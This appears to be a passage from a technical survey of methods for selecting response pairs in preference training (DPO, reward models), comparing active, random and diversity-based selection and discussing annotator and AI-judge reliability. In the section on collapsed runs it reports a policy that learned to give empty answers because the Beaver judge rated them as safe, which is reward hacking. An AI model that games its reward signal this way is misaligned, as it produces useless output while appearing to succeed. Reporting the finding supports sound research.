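The ActiveDPO experiments covered Reddit post summaries and long-form answers from the WebGPT dataset, using Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B. Each round began with three sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences labeled 50 of these pairs. The policy was then trained with DPO for four epochs before the next round, which used new responses.

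The rule ranked all 3,000 pairs together, so it selected both among prompts and among the pairs within each prompt. Each prompt had only three pairs, so the rule probably selected mostly among prompts.

Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with random choice, APO, and Muldrew and colleagues' largest-margin method. They scored each trained policy by the average reward of its responses to 100 prompts, and report that ActiveDPO consistently scored highest. In one setting, however, all the methods had about the same score by the last round, which the researchers attribute to the size of the model. When they measured how often the trained policy beat the initial one, ActiveDPO was generally ahead only in the last few rounds.

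The largest-margin method did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama 2, although its first round was good on both tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that choosing large-margin pairs exposes mistakes early in training, when the implicit reward is still inaccurate, but later mostly yields pairs the policy already ranks correctly. This fits what Muldrew and colleagues predicted about their own rule.

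The comparison with APO is less fair. Lin and colleagues implemented APO in its original form, which doesn't generate new responses as the policy improves. ActiveDPO generated new responses in every round, which may explain part of its lead. Another weakness is that the same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the policies, so a policy could score well by learning that model's quirks.

The researchers also tested whether different policies need different data. They split a fine-tuning dataset into two parts by topic and trained one copy of Gemma 2B on each. They then trained both copies on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. This result supports computing uncertainty from the policy instead of from a separate reward model, though it is a single comparison between two models.

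### When the winner is already clear

Zhao and Jun object to all rules that rank pairs by the width of an interval. Once the interval for a margin excludes zero, more labels would only measure how far ahead the winner is, which is wasted effort if the aim is to predict each pair's winner.

Their alternative measures how far an interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. If m̂ is the predicted margin and D the half-width of its confidence interval, the bounds are m̂ − D and m̂ + D. The smaller of the distances from zero to the two bounds, counted as negative if the interval doesn't contain zero, is

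min(D − m̂, D + m̂) = D − |m̂|

The rule picks the pair with the highest value. The next table shows this for the invented example, where the half-width is the sum of the two responses' standard deviations.

| Pair | Half-width | Absolute predicted margin | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| A and D | 0.7 | 3.0 | −2.3 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
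| B and D | 0.7 | 2.8 | −2.1 |
| C and D | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The rule picks A and B, the same pair as the smallest-margin rule, even though their interval is the narrowest of the six. But it gives a near tie a low score when the developer already knows that the responses are almost equal. A pair with a margin of zero and a half-width of 0.05 would score only 0.05, although the smallest-margin rule would put it first.

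A developer can widen or narrow all the intervals with one setting. When they are very narrow, the rule ranks pairs almost entirely by smallest margin, and when they are very wide, almost entirely by interval width. In the example, the choice changes from A and B to B and C once the half-widths are more than about 1.2 times those in the table. The theory is little help in choosing this setting for a real language model.

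### The saving in labels

Zhao and Jun illustrate the advantage with a pool of d pairs that share no features, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. The true margin is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small margin, ε. The measure of interest is label complexity, the number of labels a rule needs to identify every winner with confidence.

The width of the interval around a pair's margin is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels on that pair. A developer therefore needs on the order of 1/margin² labels to exclude zero from the interval. That is a small constant for the easy pairs and 1/ε² for the hard one.

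A rule that always picks the pair with the widest interval divides its labels almost evenly among the pairs. It keeps labeling the easy pairs until it has resolved the hard one, so it uses on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling a pair once its interval excludes zero, so it uses on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first expression is 10,000 and the second is 200. Both leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

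The example is close to the best case for their rule because only one pair is hard. If every pair had a margin of ε, both rules would need about d/ε² labels. Real responses also share features, so labels on one pair help to settle others.

The theory assumes that the margin is a linear function of known features and that no pair is an exact tie. Without the second assumption, the rule could keep selecting a tied pair for labeling forever. The confidence interval formula also requires that earlier labels not influence which pairs the developer chooses. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pairs based on earlier labels, so its intervals are not strictly guaranteed.

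They also propose a more elaborate method that meets this requirement. It modifies G-optimality by dividing each pair's width by the size of its margin:

minimise the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ| over all pairs in the pool

The true margins are unknown, so the method works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the margins, drops the pairs whose winners have become clear, and concentrates on the rest. At the end, it collects fresh labels for all the comparisons it has made and computes the final estimate from these new labels. This keeps the guarantee valid but requires labeling the comparisons a second time.

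Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in this method's label complexity is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method that reliably finds every winner. The factor grows with the largest true margin. It is about 2.8 if no margin exceeds 3, and about 19 if margins go up to 5.

### Whether every winner matters

A developer may not need to know the winner of every pair. If A and B are both excellent, a policy that produces either one will do well, and labels to settle which is better may not be worth collecting. Some earlier theory measures success by the quality of the response with the highest estimated reward, and by that standard the developer could stop labeling much sooner.

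Zhao and Jun reject that standard because a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order. Such errors matter if reinforcement learning uses scores for all kinds of responses, not just the best. But they acknowledge that it is still an open question how a more accurate reward model affects the trained language model, and they did not train a policy in their experiments.

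### Tests with reward models

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They used a frozen Gemma 2 model to turn the responses into vectors and trained only a linear layer on top, which fits the theory's assumptions fairly well. They collected labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The dataset has one pair per prompt, so the experiment tested selection across prompts.

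Choosing pairs by this rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random choice, the smallest-margin rule, APO, greedy D-optimal design and a method that picks the first sufficiently uncertain pair it finds. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved little. The smallest-margin rule started slowly but almost caught up by the end. One would expect this if width matters most while the estimates are poor, and the margin matters more once they are good.

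They then used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. At all three label budgets, both larger models gave higher average scores to the responses chosen with Zhao and Jun's rule than with any of the other five methods. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

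For the more elaborate method, the researchers used artificial data with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with margins between 0.61 and 1.00. The other 40 were hard, with margins between about 0.045 and 0.09. Apart from the direction that determined the winner, the hard pairs differed from one another in only one direction. They counted how many pairs had a clear winner after about 10,000 and 20,000 labels.

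Their method settled the most pairs, and the smallest-margin rule did far worse than all the others. That rule used most of its labels on the hard pairs, which were nearly all alike, so the labels gave little information about the other features. Many easy pairs therefore still had wide intervals at the end. Zhao and Jun designed the data to cause this failure, but a real pool could cause a similar one if many of its closest pairs differ in the same way, for example only in how politely the responses begin.

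## The case for random or simply varied pairs

The rules discussed so far all need scores from a model before anyone labels a pair, and poor scores can result in poor pairs. Choosing at random needs no scores. In the invented example, each of the six pairs has a one-in-six chance of being picked.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* makes the main argument for random choice. It argues that a modern language model learns most of what it needs from web text during pretraining, so preference training mostly adjusts its style and behaviour. Responses sampled from such a model are relevant to the prompt and differ from one another, which the researchers call "cheap diversity". Almost any two of them should therefore make a useful comparison, which leaves little for a selection rule to add.

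Random pairs include some near ties, some wide gaps and many pairs in between, so labeling them is a sensible hedge if it isn't clear which kind is best. As a rough estimate, if the quality of the responses to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two random responses differ by 1.1σ on average. About 28% of random pairs differ by less than 0.5σ, and about 16% by more than 2σ. Random selection also isn't affected by a scoring model's biases, such as scoring long answers too highly.

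But a varied pool also gives a selection rule a wider range of pairs to choose from. So although the argument shows that random pairs are useful, well-chosen pairs could still be better.

### Active selection against random choice

The researchers tested this on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with online DPO, in which the model generates new responses throughout training and an annotator labels them. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples each.

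Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 served as annotators. Skywork was a strong general reward model, Beaver specialised in safety, and DeBERTa was a weak model included to see whether policies would exploit it.

The active method applied Muldrew and colleagues' entropy filter, then chose the pairs with the largest implicit margin. It had the same labelling budget as random choice. The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each method.

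They measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model. Because the same judge had supplied the training labels, they also checked the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks. The table shows seven of the 27 comparisons.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, active (points) |
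|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions | Gemma 2B | Skywork | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
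| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On instruction following with those judges, the active policies scored about the same as the model they started from.

The researchers conclude that active selection has no consistent advantage, but their results look worse for it than that conclusion implies. In seven of the 27 comparisons, the accuracy change for at least one method had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across the three runs, which suggests that a run had collapsed. In the other 20, random choice had the higher win rate 16 times, and active selection never led by more than 2 points.

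### The cost of choosing

Active selection was also much slower. On an H200 graphics processor, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds for random choice. Active selection takes longer because it generates a pool of candidates and computes their entropies and margins.

If the processor costs $3 an hour, the additional 172 seconds cost about 14 cents per cycle. That is a large increase in cost when a small reward model supplies the labels, but it is probably less than the price of one expert judgement. A developer with a large pool of sampled responses has already paid for some of this processor time.

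### Runs that collapsed

The clearest exception is Gemma 2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection and rose by 0.06 points under active selection. But the standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.90 points. Two runs with almost no change and one with a loss of about 28 points would produce these figures.

In one such collapse, with the same model and judge, responses averaged 206 characters before training. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, presumably because Beaver scored an empty answer as safer than a real one. In another collapse, Llama 3.2 3B answered a question about naphthalene with a claim about an election.

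They suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings, but they don't think this justifies its overhead as a default. The evidence for greater stability is weak. By the 10-point standard above, training probably collapsed in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection. If one run collapsed in each case, that is 6 of 81 runs against 3 of 81, which could easily be chance. No combination with a GPT-5 judge shows a collapse under either method, so a better judge may protect against collapse more than a different selection rule would.

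### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested only one active rule, and Yang and colleagues had already found that choosing the largest implicit margins can be worse than choosing at random. The result isn't evidence against rules that choose near ties or pairs with uncertain scores.

It may also be a weak test of choosing pairs within a prompt. The researchers don't report how many candidates they sampled per prompt, and their definition of the active rule mentions only two. If there were only two responses per prompt, the rule could choose only which prompts to annotate.

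The labelling budget was also large, at about 10,000 pairs per run judging by the training settings, whereas Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768. Active selection should help most when labels are scarce, but comparing the final policies can't show which method would have been ahead after the first few hundred labels.

Random choice also beat the smallest-margin rule in Xu and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, and it beat the three dueling bandit rules in Melikidze and colleagues' main DPO test. Lin and colleagues expect all selection methods to perform about the same on very noisy data. They also say the differences tend to be smaller for larger models, which fits the argument about pretraining.

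But these results apply only to particular rules. Other rules did better than random choice in their developers' own tests, including Lin and colleagues' gradient criterion, Melikidze and colleagues' two rules for wide quality gaps, and Zhao and Jun's rule for training reward models. If the argument about pretraining is right, such advantages will shrink as models improve. *Random Is Hard to Beat* doesn't confirm this, because it tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and leaves open what happens at 70 billion or more.

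### One response from each cluster

Even without scores, a developer can avoid labelling pairs of nearly identical responses. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) chose varied responses for a Chinese preference dataset. They had 65 models answer each prompt, which gives 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. Labelling every pair for the 27,715 prompts in their main dataset would have taken about 58 million comparisons.

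They cut each set of 65 responses down to five:

1. They used Qwen2 7B to turn each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, by averaging the model's final-layer vectors for all the tokens. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.
2. They divided the embeddings into five clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
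3. They kept the response closest to each centre. In the cluster that contained GPT-4's response, they kept that one instead, so that every prompt had at least one good answer.

Five responses form only ten pairs, and AI judges compared all ten. A developer who can collect only one comparison per prompt could group the responses into two clusters and take one response from each.

Clustering gives unusual answers a better chance of being included. Suppose 50 of the 65 responses say much the same thing and the other 15 form four smaller groups. Five random responses would all come from the majority 26% of the time, while five well-placed clusters would cover every group. But K-means can also give a whole cluster to a few broken responses, because each cluster counts the same whatever its size.

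Models trained on the finished dataset generally did better than models trained on two other Chinese preference datasets. This is only weak evidence for clustering, because the datasets also differed in their prompts, responses and annotation methods. A fair test would compare one response per cluster with five random responses to the same prompts.

### Variety of wording, content and quality

A method that finds one kind of difference between two responses can miss another. Suppose the prompt is "How should I cook an egg?"

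| Kind of variety | One response | Another response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Boil it for eight minutes. | Leave it in boiling water for eight minutes. |
| Content | Boil it for eight minutes. | Fry it in butter for three minutes. |
| Quality | Boil it for eight minutes. | Boil it for eighty minutes. |

A label on the wording pair shows only which phrasing the annotator prefers. A label on the content pair shows which kind of answer they prefer, and a label on the quality pair corrects a mistake. The responses in the quality pair differ by a single word, so a rule that selects pairs with different words or distant embeddings would probably miss it.

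Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, measured wording and content separately. For wording, they divided the number of distinct words and short phrases in a response by its length. For content, they used the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They measured quality by the selected responses' average score from a reward model. This average doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality, since two mediocre responses can have the same average as a good one and a bad one.

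### Varied pairs against random pairs

Jinnai and Honda also tested whether varied pairs train a better policy than random pairs. They sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When they select two responses, their rule simplifies to

maximise c(y₁) + c(y₂) − λ · u(y₁, y₂)

Here u(y₁, y₂) is the similarity of the two responses' embeddings, and c(y) is the average similarity of y to the rest of the pool. The rule penalises pairs that are alike, and λ controls the size of the penalty. It also favours typical responses, because previous work on text generation found that they tend to be good. Unlike plain clustering, it therefore has some protection against choosing a response just because it is strange.

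The penalty is essential because the rule can otherwise pick identical responses. When one prompt asked for a paraphrase of a sentence about cold weather, the rule with λ = 0 picked two identical sentences, and the policy could not have learned anything from a label on them. With λ = 1, it picked two paraphrases with clearly different wording.

The researchers used a reward model as the annotator and trained the Mistral model with DPO on the same number of labels for each method. They then evaluated the results with two other reward models, Eurus and PairRM. The table shows percentage win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs with λ = 1.

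| Training data | Eurus, random | Eurus, varied | PairRM, random | PairRM, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 57.10 | 60.29 | 55.54 | 56.97 |
| Harmlessness | 68.30 | 71.62 | 67.51 | 68.76 |
| Helpfulness | 61.48 | 62.06 | 60.67 | 59.50 |

Varied pairs did better according to both judges on general instructions and harmlessness, but the judges disagreed on helpfulness. On general instructions, typical responses with no penalty for similarity did worse than random pairs, with a win rate of 55.26% according to Eurus. On four benchmarks outside the training data, including TruthfulQA, the policy trained on varied pairs scored slightly lower than the one trained on random pairs, although the differences were within the margin of error.

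This directly tests choosing two responses from a large pool, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* may not have done. However, the improvement of 1 to 3 points requires generating 128 responses per prompt instead of two. The rule uses neither a reward model nor implicit rewards, so it also works in the first round of DPO.

Huang and Goyal's DCRM seems to offer the opposite advice because it favours similar responses, but its reward margin can confirm that two similar answers differ in quality. Without scores, a developer can't distinguish an error like the eighty-minute egg from a harmless change of wording, and most labels on pairs of similar responses will be wasted. A developer should therefore look for similar responses only with a reasonably accurate reward model, and otherwise look for different ones.

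## Whether near ties teach the model or add noise

A developer who does use scores still has to choose between near ties and wide gaps. Muldrew and colleagues argue for wide gaps, and Qi and colleagues for near ties. Both cite the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction and size of the change that a labelled pair makes to the policy.

### The weight of a pair in a DPO update

For one labelled pair, the gradient is

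−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))

The middle factor is the pair's weight, which equals the probability that the policy assigned to the opposite label. If the policy gives A a 0.95 chance of beating D, the pair's weight is 0.05 if the annotator picks A and 0.95 if the annotator picks D. A pair that the policy rates as an exact tie has a weight of 0.5 whichever response the annotator picks.

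Muldrew and colleagues rely on the weight of 0.95, while Qi and colleagues set aside labels that contradict the forecast. A developer doesn't know before annotation which label a pair will get, so the average over both outcomes matters more than either one.

Neither paper contains the following calculation of that average. Suppose the policy favours one response with probability p, which is above one half, and is wrong with frequency e. The weight is 1 − p when the policy is right and p when it is wrong:

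average weight = (1 − e)(1 − p) + e · p

Subtracting one half and rearranging gives

average weight − 1/2 = 2(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2)

Since p is above one half, the right-hand side is positive only if e is also above one half. Confident forecasts therefore outweigh ties on average only if they are wrong more than half the time. The table shows the result for p = 0.95.

| Error frequency e | Contribution of labels that confirm the forecast | Contribution of labels that contradict it | Average weight |
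|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.285 | 0.320 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.570 | 0.590 |

Muldrew and colleagues are right that mistakes dominate the update when the policy is overconfident. At an error rate of 30%, mistakes supply 89% of the weight, but the average weight per pair is still below that of a tie. Yang and colleagues found an error rate of 37% for their largest within-prompt margins. At that rate, the average would be between 0.37 and 0.50 at any level of confidence.

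### What the weight leaves out

The calculation omits the last factor in the gradient, which depends on how the two responses differ. Two identical responses have a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, so the smallest-margin rule ranks them first. But their gradients cancel, so the label changes nothing. Two very different responses could still change the policy a lot with a weight of 0.1.

A large weight also doesn't make an update useful, because labels on similar pairs can push the policy in opposite directions. Take a group of pairs that differ in the same way, say because one response cites a source and the other doesn't. The policy favours the response with the source with probability p. A label that agrees pushes the policy further towards citing sources with weight 1 − p, and a label that disagrees pushes it away with weight p. The average push is

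(1 − e)(1 − p) − e · p = (1 − e) − p

The average push is the policy's accuracy on these pairs minus its stated confidence. If the policy rates the pairs as ties and annotators are split evenly, the average push is zero, even though every label has a weight of 0.5. If the policy rates them as ties but annotators choose the sourced response 80% of the time, the average push is 0.30 towards citing sources. If the policy is 95% confident and right 70% of the time, the average push is −0.25, so training makes it less confident.

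Near ties teach the policy something if one response is actually better in many of them, and pairs with large margins do so if many of those margins are overstated.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its forecasts come true. For example, among all the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.95, the favoured response should win 95% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. One groups the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the difference between stated and actual frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If 60 of 100 forecasts state 0.95 but come true 70% of the time, and the other 40 are perfectly calibrated, the error is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

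A model can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if the responses appear in random order.

Calibration varies widely. On RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.72% for an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5.18% for the best reward model built on it. A developer can also correct a model's confidence afterwards. For *WildReward* (2026), the researchers used Platt scaling, which turns a margin into a probability by

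confidence = σ(a · margin + b)

They fitted a and b on half of a labelled test set, and the error on the other half was below 3%. When a is positive, this correction keeps the margins in the same order, so a rule that picks the largest or smallest margins still picks the same pairs. But it shows how often a large margin is wrong.

There is less reason to trust the calibration of an implicit reward. The most extreme margins in Yang and colleagues' experiment averaged 21.51 before multiplication by β. With β = 0.1, this implies a confidence of about 90%, well above the accuracy they measured on similar sets. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO left a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less well calibrated than supervised fine-tuning on the same data. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the model's confidence in its own answers, not its predictions of which response people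 prefer.

The choice of pairs can distort the implicit reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which raises the implicit reward of the first response by as much as it lowers that of the second. If most labelled pairs compare the first response with the third, the first usually wins and DPO raises its implicit reward. This lowers the implicit reward of the second response, which has the highest true reward. Collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't correct the error.

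Large predicted margins are less reliable when the reward model is overconfident. Suppose it gives one response a 95% chance of winning, but such responses actually win 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is then only 0.85, not the predicted 2.9. Annotating these pairs will usually identify the right winner, but the responses will contrast much less than expected. If a developer skips annotation because the winners seem obvious, 30% of these pairs will be reversed in the training data.

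### How consistently people judge close pairs

The dispute is also about the labels. Annotators can report how strongly they prefer a response, as Meta's did for Llama 2 in 2023, and several recent studies compare how reliable weak and strong preferences are.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two model-written answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 17 of the 29 pairs where they had first called it slightly better (58.6%), and in 34 of the 46 where they had called it much better (73.9%). With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

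Two noisy answers from the same person match less often than each one reflects their real preference, so a repeat rate of 58.6% understates how reliable a single answer is. If a person picks the response they really prefer with probability q each time, the two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Repeat rates of 58.6% and 73.9% correspond to q of about 0.71 and 0.85. By this rough estimate, slight preferences are noisy but still informative. The researchers still excluded them when training their reward model, keeping only 291 of 821 judgements.

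Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found much higher agreement in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judge each pair. When they held out one person's judgement, it matched the others' preference 96.35% of the time if that preference was weak, and 100% of the time if it was moderate or strong.

But they counted only cases in which the other annotators all agreed, which inflates the figures. If three people agree, the pair counts three times, once for each person held out. If they split two to one, the pair counts only once, because the remaining two agree only when the dissenter is held out. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that their test doesn't show that strength ratings are calibrated.

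Agreement also depends on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, although they were more consistent when the gap was large. Jin and colleagues found that people judging their Chinese preference data agreed nearly 80% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a slight preference is equally reliable on every task.

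### How AI judges handle close pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the same effect in AI judges. Six models judged which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the true gaps came from human ratings. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text in both orders, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest. The last column shows how often the judge preferred whichever text came first, among the pairs on which it was inconsistent.

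| Judge | Texts | Consistent, smallest gaps (%) | Consistent, largest gaps (%) | First text preferred when inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | School texts | 66 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | School texts | 57 | 96 | 99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | School texts | 9 | 46 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Essays | 62 | 84 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Essays | 77 | 94 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Essays | 78 | 95 | 86 |

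All the judges were less consistent on close pairs, and the errors were largely systematic. When GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent, it nearly always chose the first text when comparing school texts and the second when comparing essays.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) models a judge's preference for the response in the first position as the sum of a quality preference q and a position bias b. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of q but leaves b unchanged, so a developer can separate the two by collecting verdicts in both orders. The bias decides the verdict only when it is larger than the quality preference, which is why it mostly affects near ties. In that study, a Nemotron judge showed mostly position bias, while a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge tracked quality despite a small bias.

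A verdict that changes when the two responses are swapped is nearly worthless as a label. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference answers in the JudgeBench benchmark. The judges' original verdicts matched the reference on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict, and on 60% to 69% of the others. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it identifies many of the labels that are no better than chance.

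### How long a close comparison takes

Close pairs would be a poor use of an annotation budget if people took much longer to judge them, and research on other kinds of choice suggests they might. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, explains that people take longer to choose, and reverse their choices more often, when the options are nearly equal in value. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants who faced the same moral dilemma several times took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one.

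The effect almost disappears for language model responses. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, analysed labelling times in MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair. The correlation between labelling time and agreement among annotators was −0.05 overall, and typically −0.08 within one annotator's work. Labelling time correlated more strongly with text length, at 0.47. Annotators apparently spend most of their time reading, which they have to do however close the pair is.

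A developer who pays by the hour would therefore save more by choosing shorter responses than by avoiding close pairs. This weakens the objection that experiments like Yang and colleagues' treat every label as equally expensive. But MultiPref's annotators judged ordinary pairs, and a set of only near ties could be more tiring.

### The number of votes needed to settle a tie

The cost of close pairs looks much worse if each one needs a reliable winner. Suppose every annotator independently prefers the better response with probability p. By the normal approximation, a majority of n votes is right 95% of the time when

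n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For A and B in the invented example, where the forecast is p = 0.55, this gives about 270 votes. The number falls to 65 for p = 0.60 and 14 for p = 0.70. For A and D, where p = 0.95, one vote is enough.

Near ties can still teach the model because training pools evidence over many pairs, so no single label has to be reliable. Suppose that on each of 270 prompts, one response is more direct than the other, and annotators prefer the more direct one 55% of the time. Labeling each pair once gives about as much evidence that people like directness as collecting 270 votes on a single pair, and it covers a wider range of prompts. The policy can learn the weak preference even though 45% of the labels favor the less direct response.

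Brocai and Becker make a similar argument about rankings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log probability by exactly the true gap. The gap is 0.2 for A and B and 3.0 for A and D, so an error on the close pair does little harm. Across their judges and datasets, consistency on pairs with large gaps correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For pairs with small gaps, the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 12 data points.

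Pooling labels is harder in preference training than in a ranking, where each text appears in many comparisons. In the HelpSteer3 data that Khorasani and colleagues used, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts had only one distinct pair. The policy can pool these labels only by learning what the pairs have in common. If it trains for too long, it may memorise the individual labels instead, because the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin in favour of the labelled winner grows.

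### When pooling doesn't help

Pooling labels averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose annotators prefer the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A thousand labels on such pairs would teach the policy to write longer answers, and more labels would strengthen that tendency. Length bias distorts labels most on near ties. The 60% preference is equivalent to a bonus of 0.41 for the longer response. On a pair with a gap of 3.0, the same bonus would change the better response's chance of winning from 95% to 93% if it is shorter, or to 97% if it is longer.

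*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging legal work, tested for this bias. The researchers rewrote the lower-quality answers in 300 comparisons so that the longer answer became the shorter one, then had returning annotators judge the pairs again. A developer could run the same check on a sample of near ties.

Position bias is easier to deal with because it depends on the order of the responses, not on the responses themselves. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), human annotators showed no bias towards the first or second response. For AI judges, presenting the responses in random order, as Muldrew and colleagues did, turns the bias into random noise. This keeps the policy from learning a false preference, but if the judge always picks the same position on near ties, the policy learns nothing from those pairs about which response is better.

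Asking the same judge repeatedly may not expose the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with a repeat reliability above 0.95 can still have a severe position bias. Agreement between different AI judges doesn't prove they are accurate either. Jin and colleagues' AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but shared biases could explain part of that agreement.

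Pooling also can't help when the true gap is zero, because there is nothing to learn. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), preference datasets rarely let annotators mark a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, and 148 of its 821 judgements (about 18%) were ties. Without that option, those labels would have recorded a preference that the annotator didn't have. Allowing ties lets the developer leave out these pairs, although it has already paid for the judgements.

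### Keeping weak preferences without trusting them fully

A developer can keep slight preferences and train on them differently from strong ones. Khorasani and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that a stronger stated preference requires a larger implicit reward margin. They combined this with length normalisation and a learned scale for each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had win rates of 68.00% and 65.31% against ordinary DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts. These results come from all three changes together, so they don't show how much the strength ratings contributed.

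Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to give larger margins to pairs with stronger preferences, and measured preference strength in several ways. The table shows average scores on RewardBench 2 over 30 runs.

| Strength information | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry training) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Labelling time | 47.2 |
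| Random numbers | 47.7 |

Agreement between annotators helped most, but measuring it requires several judgements per pair. Stated strength of preference made little difference on this benchmark, although it raised accuracy on new MultiPref pairs from 70.9% to 73.9%. Labelling time helped no more than random numbers, as expected from its weak correlation with agreement.

### A measurement that would decide the matter

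The dispute depends on whether annotators can consistently choose between responses that the policy scores alike. A developer could divide a pool into bands by predicted margin, draw 400 pairs at random from each, and have two people judge every pair independently. If they agreed about 50% of the time in the lowest band, most of those pairs would be true ties or too noisy to be useful. If they agreed 68% of the time, a typical single label would be right about 80% of the time, and the responses would really differ despite their small margins. The standard error with 400 pairs is at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these results easily. In the highest band, the same labels would show how often annotators prefer the response that the policy scores much lower.

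A fixed reward model like Yang and colleagues' annotator can't provide this measurement. Khorasani and colleagues point out that doubling both the true gap and the noise for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. So even with human annotators, agreement near 50% could come from two equally good answers or from an unclear prompt that people interpret differently.

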